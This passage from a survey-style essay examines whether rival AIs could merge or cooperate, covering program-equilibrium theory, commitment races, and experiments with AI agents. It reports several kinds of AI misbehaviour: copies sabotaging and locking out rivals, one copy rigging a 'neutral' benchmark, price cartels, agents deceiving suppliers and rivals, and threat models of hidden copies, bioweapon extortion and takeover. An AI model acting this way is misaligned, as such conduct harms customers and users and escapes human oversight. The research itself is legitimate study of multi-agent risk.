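All the formulas above assume that each AI has a utility function it can show to the others. Present AI systems are neural networks, and whatever goals they have are encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Dai suggested in 2008 that an intelligence may begin with aims that do not fit the theory, such as answering philosophical questions, and that once it has satisfied them, what remains might look like ordinary optimisation.

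AIs may be able to merge without writing their goals down. If two AIs could find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, they could build a successor that maximised a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If those parts were too entangled with the rest of the network to separate, AIs with more separable goals might still emerge and gain an advantage from being able to merge. This depends on separable designs being nearly as capable as others, which nobody has shown.

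Copying the two evaluators would not be enough for bargaining, because the parties would also need a common scale for their utilities. Multiplying an AI's utilities by ten changes none of its choices, but it has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by ten. Each party would therefore gain by misreporting how strongly it cared, and Critch listed giving the parties a reason to be honest among the hardest problems that remained. A treaty over resources needs much less insight into the parties' minds, so it seems more feasible than a true merger for AIs built like today's.

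### Hidden resources and threats

An AI could join a merger and secretly keep something back, such as copies of itself hidden on computers around the world. Those copies would make it harder to punish than a person, who has only one body, and inspectors would never be certain that they had found everything.

Where power depends on scale, it might not matter if one AI secretly kept 5 per cent of all resources out of the merger. The successor, with the other 95 per cent, would be 19 times as large, and it would pull further ahead if growth speeds up with size. But a hidden stock of engineered viruses could be dangerous however small it was, so a merger would be safest between AIs that could survive the worst thing the other might have concealed.

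Threats are a problem even when nobody hides anything. Because bargaining starts from the disagreement point, a party can gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose A builds a weapon that, if the talks failed, would reduce B's expected share from 32 units to 10 and A's own from 48 to 44. Nash's formula now gives A 67 units and B 33, instead of 58 and 42. A has gained 9 units from a weapon it would prefer never to use, and B has an equally good reason to build one.

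AI Futures Project's scenario contains a bargain of this kind. Two AIs hostile to human control estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world. But they have prepared biological weapons, and the opposing AI wants to avoid deaths and dislikes risk, so they get three-quarters of space in a deal that is hard to classify as either negotiation or extortion.

One answer is that clever AIs would skip the arms race, because they could predict how it would end and set the terms of a merger accordingly. That would save resources, but the side with the better threats would still get more. Another answer is for each AI to commit to ignoring threats made only to extract concessions. To do this, the AIs would need to agree on what each would have done if it had not been trying to influence the other, and no accepted theory defines that. Critch warned that without a better decision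 theory, the parties might build a successor vulnerable to extortion.

### Whether coordination would improve gradually

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues against the idea that AIs will suddenly become able to merge. He says that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and that present AIs cannot merge at all. He expects coordination to improve gradually, and at different rates in different systems. Humans would probably hand over most decisions to AIs while those AIs were only modestly better than people at working together. Any concentration of power would then be visible early, and people could respond before it went too far. In the meantime, AIs with different goals would have the same reason as humans to rely on trade, compromise and law, since even the strong usually do better by these means than by war.

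Gradual progress can still end in a singleton. Barnett's argument is mainly about timing. It counts against the claim that a multipolar period would be short, but leaves open what would follow it.

A gradual improvement can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the example above, merging is better than war only if the successor has less than a 20 per cent chance of going wrong. If that chance fell steadily from 30 per cent to 10 per cent over several years, the two AIs would have no reason to merge at first and a strong reason later, with little outward change in between. But the threshold would differ between pairs, because it depends on how destructive a war would be and on what the AIs could achieve without merging, for example by reading each other's code. Some pairs would probably merge well before others, and the first mergers would give everyone else some warning.

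## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

AIs that do not merge might still be able to trust one another if each could read the other's code. A program's code determines what it will do, whereas a government can only promise to keep a bargain. Some writers therefore expect separate superintelligences to behave like a single agent. The theory behind this view shows that programs can cooperate where people would be expected to fail, but it does not establish whether the programs would reach a bargain or which one they would reach.

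### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined people who send programs to play a game for them. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses a move. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma about an arms treaty, complying counts as cooperating and cheating as defecting. Both sides could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

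Two such programs cooperate, and each side gets 3. A side that submits anything else faces a program that defects, so it gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching, even though they play only once and nobody enforces the treaty. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

The arrangement is brittle. If one side adds a comment to its program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the program behaves the same. The same happens if the two sides use different programming languages. A list of other acceptable programs would help only with programs somebody had thought of in advance.

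Exact matching would therefore do little to help rival AIs from different developers cooperate. It works much better for copies of one system, because they can recognise each other by comparing files, without understanding what the files do.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

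Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is harder to see, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both must defect.

Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$". Löb's theorem covers statements that a proof would make true:

$$\text{if the system can prove } \Box P \to P, \text{ then it can prove } P$$

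Let $P$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If $P$ had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, because the proof would show that the other cooperates. So if $P$ is provable, it is true, and this implication is itself provable from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is therefore provable, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The argument that two FairBots cooperate uses a sentence that refers to itself, which formal arithmetic allows. Let $L$ be the sentence "If $L$ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate."

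1. Suppose that $L$ has a proof.
2. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $L$ has a proof.
3. Combining this with $L$ itself gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
4. The FairBots find that proof and cooperate.
5. We have now shown that if $L$ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But that is exactly what $L$ states, so we have proved $L$.
6. Since $L$ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

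*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the theorem as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different proof systems.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so with the payoffs used here it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

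PrudentBot's extra test needs a stronger proof system. To show that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot must show that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation will fail. This means showing that arithmetic never proves a falsehood of this kind, which, by Gödel's theorem, can't be proved within arithmetic itself. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that arithmetic is consistent.

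No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code, including good behaviour. One of their examples cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with an unconditional defector, so it defects against FairBot, which would not. The best program for an AI to adopt therefore depends on which programs the others have adopted.

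### Limited computing power

FairBot as first described can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to $k$ characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two such FairBots cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including Critch, guessed the outcome wrong at first. His result extends to any pair of programs that each cooperate when they find a reasonably short proof that the other will.

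If a program looks for a proof by searching through every possible text, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, suggest that the programs can try likely proofs first. If the first proof they try is the right one, both finish in a fraction of a second. But someone has to guess in advance which proof will be needed, and that is easiest when the programs follow a common standard.

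Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided proofs altogether. His program usually simulates its opponent and copies whatever the opponent does in the simulation. If two such programs did nothing else, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. So the program also has a small probability, $\varepsilon$, of cooperating at once without running a simulation. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 per cent, the chain stops after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. An opponent that always defects gets

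$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.15$$

on average, when it could have had 3 by cooperating. The method also works on programs that nobody understands, since it only has to run them.

Simulation runs into two problems with three or more players. If each program has a 95 per cent chance of simulating each of two others, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never finish. Simulating only one opponent, picked at random, avoids this, but a program that sees its opponent defect cannot tell whether that opponent is cheating or punishing a third player for cheating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop simulating. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every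 outcome that exact matching can.

### When friendly programs fail

Programs that look cooperative do not always cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell compared the length-limited FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CUPODs with a large enough $k$ defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC, since it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by the same theorem such a proof exists, and they find it.

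Critch and colleagues thought that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations that get along because neither knows enough to expect betrayal might betray each other once each can see how the other works. If so, greater transparency could start conflicts between AIs as well as prevent them, depending on what each AI does when it is unsure.

They also asked what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, and guessed that DUPOC would defect while CUPOD cooperated. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved this. It used a proof system that treats the labels "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Each statement is the other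 with the labels swapped, so the searches succeed or fail together. They can't both succeed, because CUPOD would then defect even though DUPOC had proved that it would cooperate. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects by default and CUPOD cooperates by default. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0.

Other pairings are still undecided. In some, one program cooperates only because its search for a proof failed, and its opponent has to prove this failure with a proof no longer than its own limit allows. Whether the opponent can do this depends on an open problem in logic. Two programs can therefore read all of each other's code and still be unable to work out in time what the other will do.

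### Many possible bargains

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, of a type known as a *folk theorem*. Some program equilibrium exists for every outcome that the players could reach in which each gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. The programs contain the agreed moves and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, the programs make the agreed moves, but if one differs, the others punish the player who submitted it.

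In the treaty example, each AI can guarantee itself 1 by cheating. These are some of the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Can programs sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always comply | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| A cheats half the time, B always complies | 3.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| B cheats half the time, A always complies | 1.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Both always cheat | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A always cheats, B always complies | 4 | 0 | No, because B can guarantee itself 1 |

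An outsider could mistake any of the first three outcomes for the choices of a single agent that gave some fixed weight to A's interests and some to B's. The fourth doesn't look like the choice of such an agent, but it remains an equilibrium however well the AIs can read each other's code. Code reading therefore makes it possible for the AIs to act like a single agent, but the folk theorem gives no reason to expect this over the alternatives.

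There is some evidence that cooperation would win in simple cases. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program playing a prisoner's dilemma, with the more successful kinds becoming more common. When the programs could read each other's code completely, every population ended up fully cooperative. But the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious fair outcome that is good for both sides, and cases where each good outcome favours one side over the other are harder.

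*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants must agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to A's owner and 1 to B's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, both owners get nothing. Suppose each owner is fairly confident that the other has submitted a flexible program, one that holds out for its owner's favourite time but gives way to a program that never does. The best reply to a flexible program is one that never gives way, so both owners submit one, the assistants choose different times, and both owners get nothing. Each program can read the other's code perfectly, but they still fail to agree because neither contains an instruction to give way.

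According to Barasz and colleagues, programs like FairBot turn any finite game between them into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but do not solve that problem. Barasz and colleagues expected this problem to be worse with more players. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only one player switching programs at a time. If three AIs divide 90 units by majority vote and take 30 each, two of them could switch together to programs that give themselves 45 each, and the third could not stop them.

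### Commitment races

As Bostrom pointed out, an AI could tilt the bargaining in its own favour by committing itself first. The usual model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare or swerve:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A commits to daring first, B's best choice is to swerve. If both commit at once, they crash.

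Kokotajlo has called this a *commitment race*. An AI in effect moves second if it works out what its rival has committed to before it decides for itself, whatever the order in time. An AI can therefore benefit from committing early, when it still knows little about the world or its rivals and is most likely to make a disastrous mistake. AIs can also make such commitments far more easily than people can, by changing their own code.

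Even defensive commitments can cause conflict. Two AIs might each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different formulas for fairness. Each would then treat the other's honest offer as extortion, and their commitments would require both to fight.

Yudkowsky answered that a sensible agent would not give in just because somebody else had committed first. Suppose A and B must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, B thinks $5 each is fair, and A demands $6. B can accept with a probability slightly below five in six. A can then expect slightly less than $5 on average, so the demand gains it nothing, and the deal still usually goes through. But an honest disagreement about fairness also leads to a breakdown about one time in six. That risk may be tolerable with $10 at stake, but it would be very high if a breakdown meant war between superintelligences.

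Dai doubted that anyone could turn this answer into a general theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and he reported that everyone who had worked on it seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Kokotajlo was more hopeful. He thought capable AIs would probably do at least as well as people do, by relying on learned norms and a general resistance to exploitation. Aggressive commitments are also unlikely to succeed when many agents refuse to be bullied.

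The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an AI could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now thinks the proposal might only stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

### Making disagreement cheaper

AIs that cannot agree on who should yield might still agree to make a conflict less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the rules that leaves no player worse off, however they would otherwise have played. Drawing lots instead of fighting, as described earlier, is one example.

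DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé built such improvements into programs that can renegotiate. The programs first work out what would happen by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs would replace it with the same better outcome, they make the switch. In the meeting example, they could replace any mismatch with the third time, so that each owner gets 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about what the players expect of each other, each has reason to accept at least this improvement. In general, the proof guarantees each player only the least it would get in any efficient outcome. Tossing a coin between the first two times would give each owner 2 on average, but the programs might still fail to agree on it.

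Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, had the players commit to a substitute game with symbolic moves, whose result then determines their real actions and any payments between them. In their version of Chicken, B can also concede outright, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never do this by default, because swerving is always better for it. But 8 is more than the two get between them in any other outcome, so with suitable payments from A, both can benefit from it. The substitute game replaces each payoff $v$ with $0.5v + 2.5$:

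| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **A swerves** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Neither player is worse off in any cell, and a crash now does much less harm. Because the new payoffs keep the same order and proportions as the old ones, each player can expect the contest to go as it would have before, so they don't have to agree on who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that if the players can sell outsiders a stake in the result, such improvements exist in almost every game where the total payoff is not fixed.

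These methods could prevent much of the damage that rival AIs might do to each other. They would not unite the rivals, because the substitute game works only because it preserves the original contest. If AIs adopted these methods widely, a multipolar world would be safer for them, and they would have less reason to merge.

### What would have to hold in practice

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and answered "no, not yet". They thought the most artificial part of their model was the perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

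An AI that reads its rival's code must know that the rival is actually running it. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if every player can change what it does without changing what the others see, code reading adds no new stable outcomes in which each player submits a single program. In the treaty example, both sides would go back to cheating. Testing the rival's behaviour can't fully replace verifying its code, because an AI that can recognise a test could comply only during tests. Building the joint successor described earlier is one way to avoid this problem. The model also assumes that a program stays the same after others have read it, but an AI that keeps learning may behave differently a month later.

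Hidden copies are as much of a problem here as in a merger. In the model, each player submits one program, which controls everything the player does. An AI with a secret copy of itself has in effect entered a second player whose code the other players have not seen.

Even with honest disclosure, the rival has to understand what it reads. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that if a program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. The proofs that Duclaux and colleagues published in November 2026 concern programs a few lines long. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind these proofs in about two months, so the labour of writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle, but it is much less clear what one could usefully prove about a large network. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains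 to connect their toy programs with large language models. They hope that interpretability research, which tries to explain the computations inside a network, will identify features that other agents could reason about.

Simulation avoids this difficulty because it requires only a working copy of the rival. But an AI that gives its rival such a copy also gives away its abilities and lets the rival search the copy for weaknesses at leisure.

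Perhaps AIs could cooperate without proofs, by forming rough models of how likely each is to cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell offer a related result for programs whose behaviour is uncertain. They modified DUPOC to look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with a probability of at least $q$, and to cooperate with probability $q$ if it finds one. Two such programs both cooperate with a probability of at least $2q - 1$, which is 80 per cent when $q$ is 0.9. Because each program still needs a strict proof about the other, the result does not show that a rough model would be enough.

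Duclaux and colleagues come closer in their simulations. They gave the programs only partial information about which of the eight kinds they were facing, and measured how much of the uncertainty this information removed. In one set of runs, the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent confident that their opponent was of a suitable kind. Both sides always defected when the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, but every simulated population became fully cooperative at 48 per cent. Programs that needed only 50 per cent confidence required much less information, and programs that needed certainty required complete information. A real AI would face a harder task, since its rival might not be one of eight known programs.

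The more A could gain by betraying B, the more accurate B's rough model of A must be. Suppose B predicts whether A will comply with the treaty or cheat, and then does the same. If B's predictions are right with probability $r$, A gets $3r$ on average by complying and $r + 4(1 - r)$ by cheating, so complying is better if $r$ is greater than two-thirds. If cheating a compliant B would instead give A 100, because A could then seize everything B had, B's predictions would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time. Rough models might therefore be accurate enough for ordinary trade between AIs long before they are accurate enough for a bargain in which one betrayal would be decisive.

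## How well present AI systems cooperate with one another

The theory of code-reading programs describes what ideal agents could do. Experiments show how well existing AI systems cooperate, though these systems are much weaker than a superintelligence would be. Most of the experiments use language models as *agents*, which carry out tasks step by step with tools such as a code editor, a shared database or email.

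*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that groups of AIs can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents with a shared goal get in each other's way. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fight even though a deal would be better for all of them. In *collusion*, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Miscoordination and conflict count against the premise that AIs coordinate easily, while collusion counts in its favour.

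It also matters who arranged the cooperation. If a company gives a thousand copies of a model one task and a chain of command, they work together because the company set them up to. Cooperation that arises between systems with different goals is much better evidence that rival superintelligences would unite.

### Teams with a single goal

Large teams of copies of an AI model can now do difficult work together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. One agent led the team, and the other 999 helped. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, 47 results from an earlier version of the proof and a one-sentence outline of the usual route. The agents divided up the work themselves, using a shared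 database to claim tasks and leave notes, and finished in 28.7 hours.

A researcher and dozens of agents had completed the earlier version in September, taking 11 days and producing three times as much output. The comparison favors the later, larger team, which had a newer model and some of the earlier results. In the September project, the agents shared a goal, but their first attempts failed because they lost track of one another's work and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a reliable shared record of which parts of the proof were still missing.

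OpenAI has used even larger teams. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports an 88-hour run.

Mathematics suits such teams because a proof splits into many pieces and a computer can check each one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a task that suits them less well, in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that reached the main version of the game fell steeply as the teams grew. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files without causing a backlog. All the games were bad, and making one agent the chief executive made little difference.

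Teamwork does not always add much. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to find security flaws in 15 software projects, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The team found 266 flaws and the lone agents found 21, but the team generated about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. However, the two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, because members of the team built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

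Another Anthropic experiment measured how far a group falls short of a single agent. Four copies of a model had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or investment. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each copy also had facts of its own that should have changed the decision. A single copy with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion and a vote, groups of Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models.

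Most groups of copies failed to pool what they knew, even though they had the same aim. This is some evidence against Dai's argument that AI workers with the same aims would take almost no effort to coordinate. The Mythos 5 result suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, so it may be small for superintelligences.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. It showed that ordinary coordination failures between agents could be enough to make a business lose money.

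### Copies with conflicting tasks

Copies of one model do not necessarily work together if they have different instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The company designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

Anthropic gave copies of the same model conflicting orders, and ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended with one copy locking the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.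 The copies typically worked out that their orders conflicted, apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide.

This experiment is some of the best evidence that more capable models are better at making peace. But Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating, and Anthropic concluded that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence. The newer models were also trained differently from the older ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from intelligence.

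In several runs, three Mythos 5 copies with incompatible goals agreed to test the speed of each version and keep the fastest. The copy working in the programming language Rust proposed the contest partly because it expected to win, and it looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the software without resisting. The treaty route similarly requires agents to devise a way to settle their disputes and then keep to the result.

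The losers had little at stake, though, because their goals were tasks a user had given them a few hours earlier, and a human could reverse the result. An AI that had lost control of resources it wanted for its own purposes would have far more reason to break the agreement. The copies could also turn to a human with authority over all of them, which independent superintelligences could not do.

### When copies all make the same mistake

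Copies can also fail because they think alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. This is a particularly bad mistake for copies, because if they always make the same move, they can't gain an advantage over one another by defecting, so they do best to cooperate.

In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. They had no separate way to coordinate, and quickly flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Submitting at different times would have helped, but identical agents in identical situations have difficulty choosing different times. A shared forum can solve the problem if the agents use it to agree on rules.

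Similarity therefore helps when agents need to make the same choice and hurts when they need to make different ones. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different backgrounds and developers.

### Models that read each other's programs

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can use them to test the theory of program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 88 per cent. It was still right 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced almost every name in the code with random characters, so it was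 not relying on names such as "Tit for Tat". Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

Predictions this accurate would be good enough for the earlier arms treaty, but not for the version in which one betrayal could win everything, which required 98 per cent accuracy. This comparison is rough because an AI trying to hide its intentions would be much harder to predict than a program from a public library. But o4-mini is well over a year old, and current models would probably do better.

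The theory in the last section mostly relied on proofs, whereas these models estimate what a program will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a parallel study, also treats language models as approximate interpreters that might make program equilibrium practical.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. The agents all ran on Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Some were told to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Each match had ten stages. After the first stage, each agent could study its opponent's last program before writing a new one.

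The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Programs that inspected the opponent's code during play were most common in the first stage and much rarer afterwards. The agents were therefore cooperating largely by responding to past behaviour, which is of little use for a decision that rivals make only once, such as whether to hand over their weapons.

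Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common over time. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. These results are less encouraging than those of Duclaux and colleagues, in whose simulations programs that could read all of each other's code always ended up cooperating. Language models can write programs that nobody has analysed, and may not write the ones that theorists recommend.

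Each game had only two players, and each saw the other's code. The models' training data also probably included a great deal about tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggested that the Coin Game's result might differ because good strategies for it are harder to express in a program. If so, cooperation that works in a textbook game might be slow to appear in unfamiliar situations, where superintelligences would have to make most of their bargains.

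### Price-fixing

Sellers who keep prices high together are cooperating at their customers' expense. This is illegal if they explicitly agree to it, but software can reach the same result without an agreement. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed this with *Q-learning*, a simple method by which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Two such programs that set prices repeatedly learned to charge more than they would in a competitive market.

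There is also evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose where two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. Whether prices end up competitive can also depend on how the software learns. Some programs learn only from the prices they have charged, while others also learn from what other prices would have earned.

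Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer extended these experiments to language models in 2024 and found that the models reached above-competitive prices without being told to collude. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they described their study as the first of its kind. Models can also divide a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which firms run by language models, each selling several products, came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly.

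In a more recent Anthropic test, three to eight copies of Claude sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the copies had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

A simple model shows why such arrangements can last. Suppose *n* sellers share a market equally. One of them could take the whole market for a day by charging slightly less, but the others would then start a price war that left nobody with any profit. If each seller values tomorrow's profit at δ times today's, keeping to the agreed price is better when

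$$\frac{1}{n} \times \frac{1}{1 - \delta} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Collusion requires δ to be above 0.5 with two sellers and above 0.875 with eight. Economists therefore expect collusion to be harder with more firms, and laboratory experiments with people support this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that collusion is harder when sellers differ in patience, because the least patient one gains most by cheating. But software can change its prices many times a day, so δ from one round to the next may be very close to 1. Patient superintelligences could easily meet the condition even in large numbers.

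Under the same model, price-fixing reveals little about war, because a price war deters cheating only if the cheated sellers are still there to start one. If one superintelligence could destroy the others by betraying them, nobody would be left to punish it, and no amount of patience would make the agreement safe. Present experiments show that AIs can sustain cooperation when every betrayal is survivable, but the merger and treaty routes need cooperation at a stage when a betrayal might destroy the other parties.

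### Rivals from different companies

Copies of Claude may collude easily because each can guess what the others will do. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run a simulated market in which different companies' models compete. Each model manages a vending machine at the same location for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms.

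Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes three AI models that bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle and sold them from competing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its profit by one cent a bottle, but if customers always bought from the cheapest machine, it would have tripled its sales until the others responded. Within a few messages, the models had found a deal that would have benefited all three, but nothing enforced it.

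Two months later, Andon Labs tested newer models, and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three did not collude in any of their four games. The change is especially clear in Claude, since Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered the idea about thirty times and rejected it every time. The new models were not generally more honest, since all three deceived their suppliers and Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals.

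Whether present models collude seems to depend more on their training than on their intelligence. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced earlier cartels to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and that the cartels disappeared when it left this training out of Opus 4.8. Their disappearance in a newer version suggests that collusion does not come automatically with intelligence. Opus 5.5 evidently understood how to collude and declined. Its refusal is poor evidence about what AIs with different training could do, but it does show that a model can be able to coordinate with others and still be unwilling to.

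Anderson argues that every way of training agents to deal with one another has its own risks. Agents trained as subordinates may follow other agents too readily, and some have coordinated when their developers meant them to work independently. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions may encourage them to claim credit for others' work, while competitive training may make them exploitative. How well future AIs cooperate may therefore depend heavily on choices developers make before those AIs meet.

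Cooperation with a rival also requires knowing when it is lying. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it to check. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models' decisions fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Better detection of lies should make honest bargains easier to reach. But the liar in this test followed a script, and a rival superintelligence would keep improving its deceptions as others improved at detecting them.

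### Diversity as a safeguard

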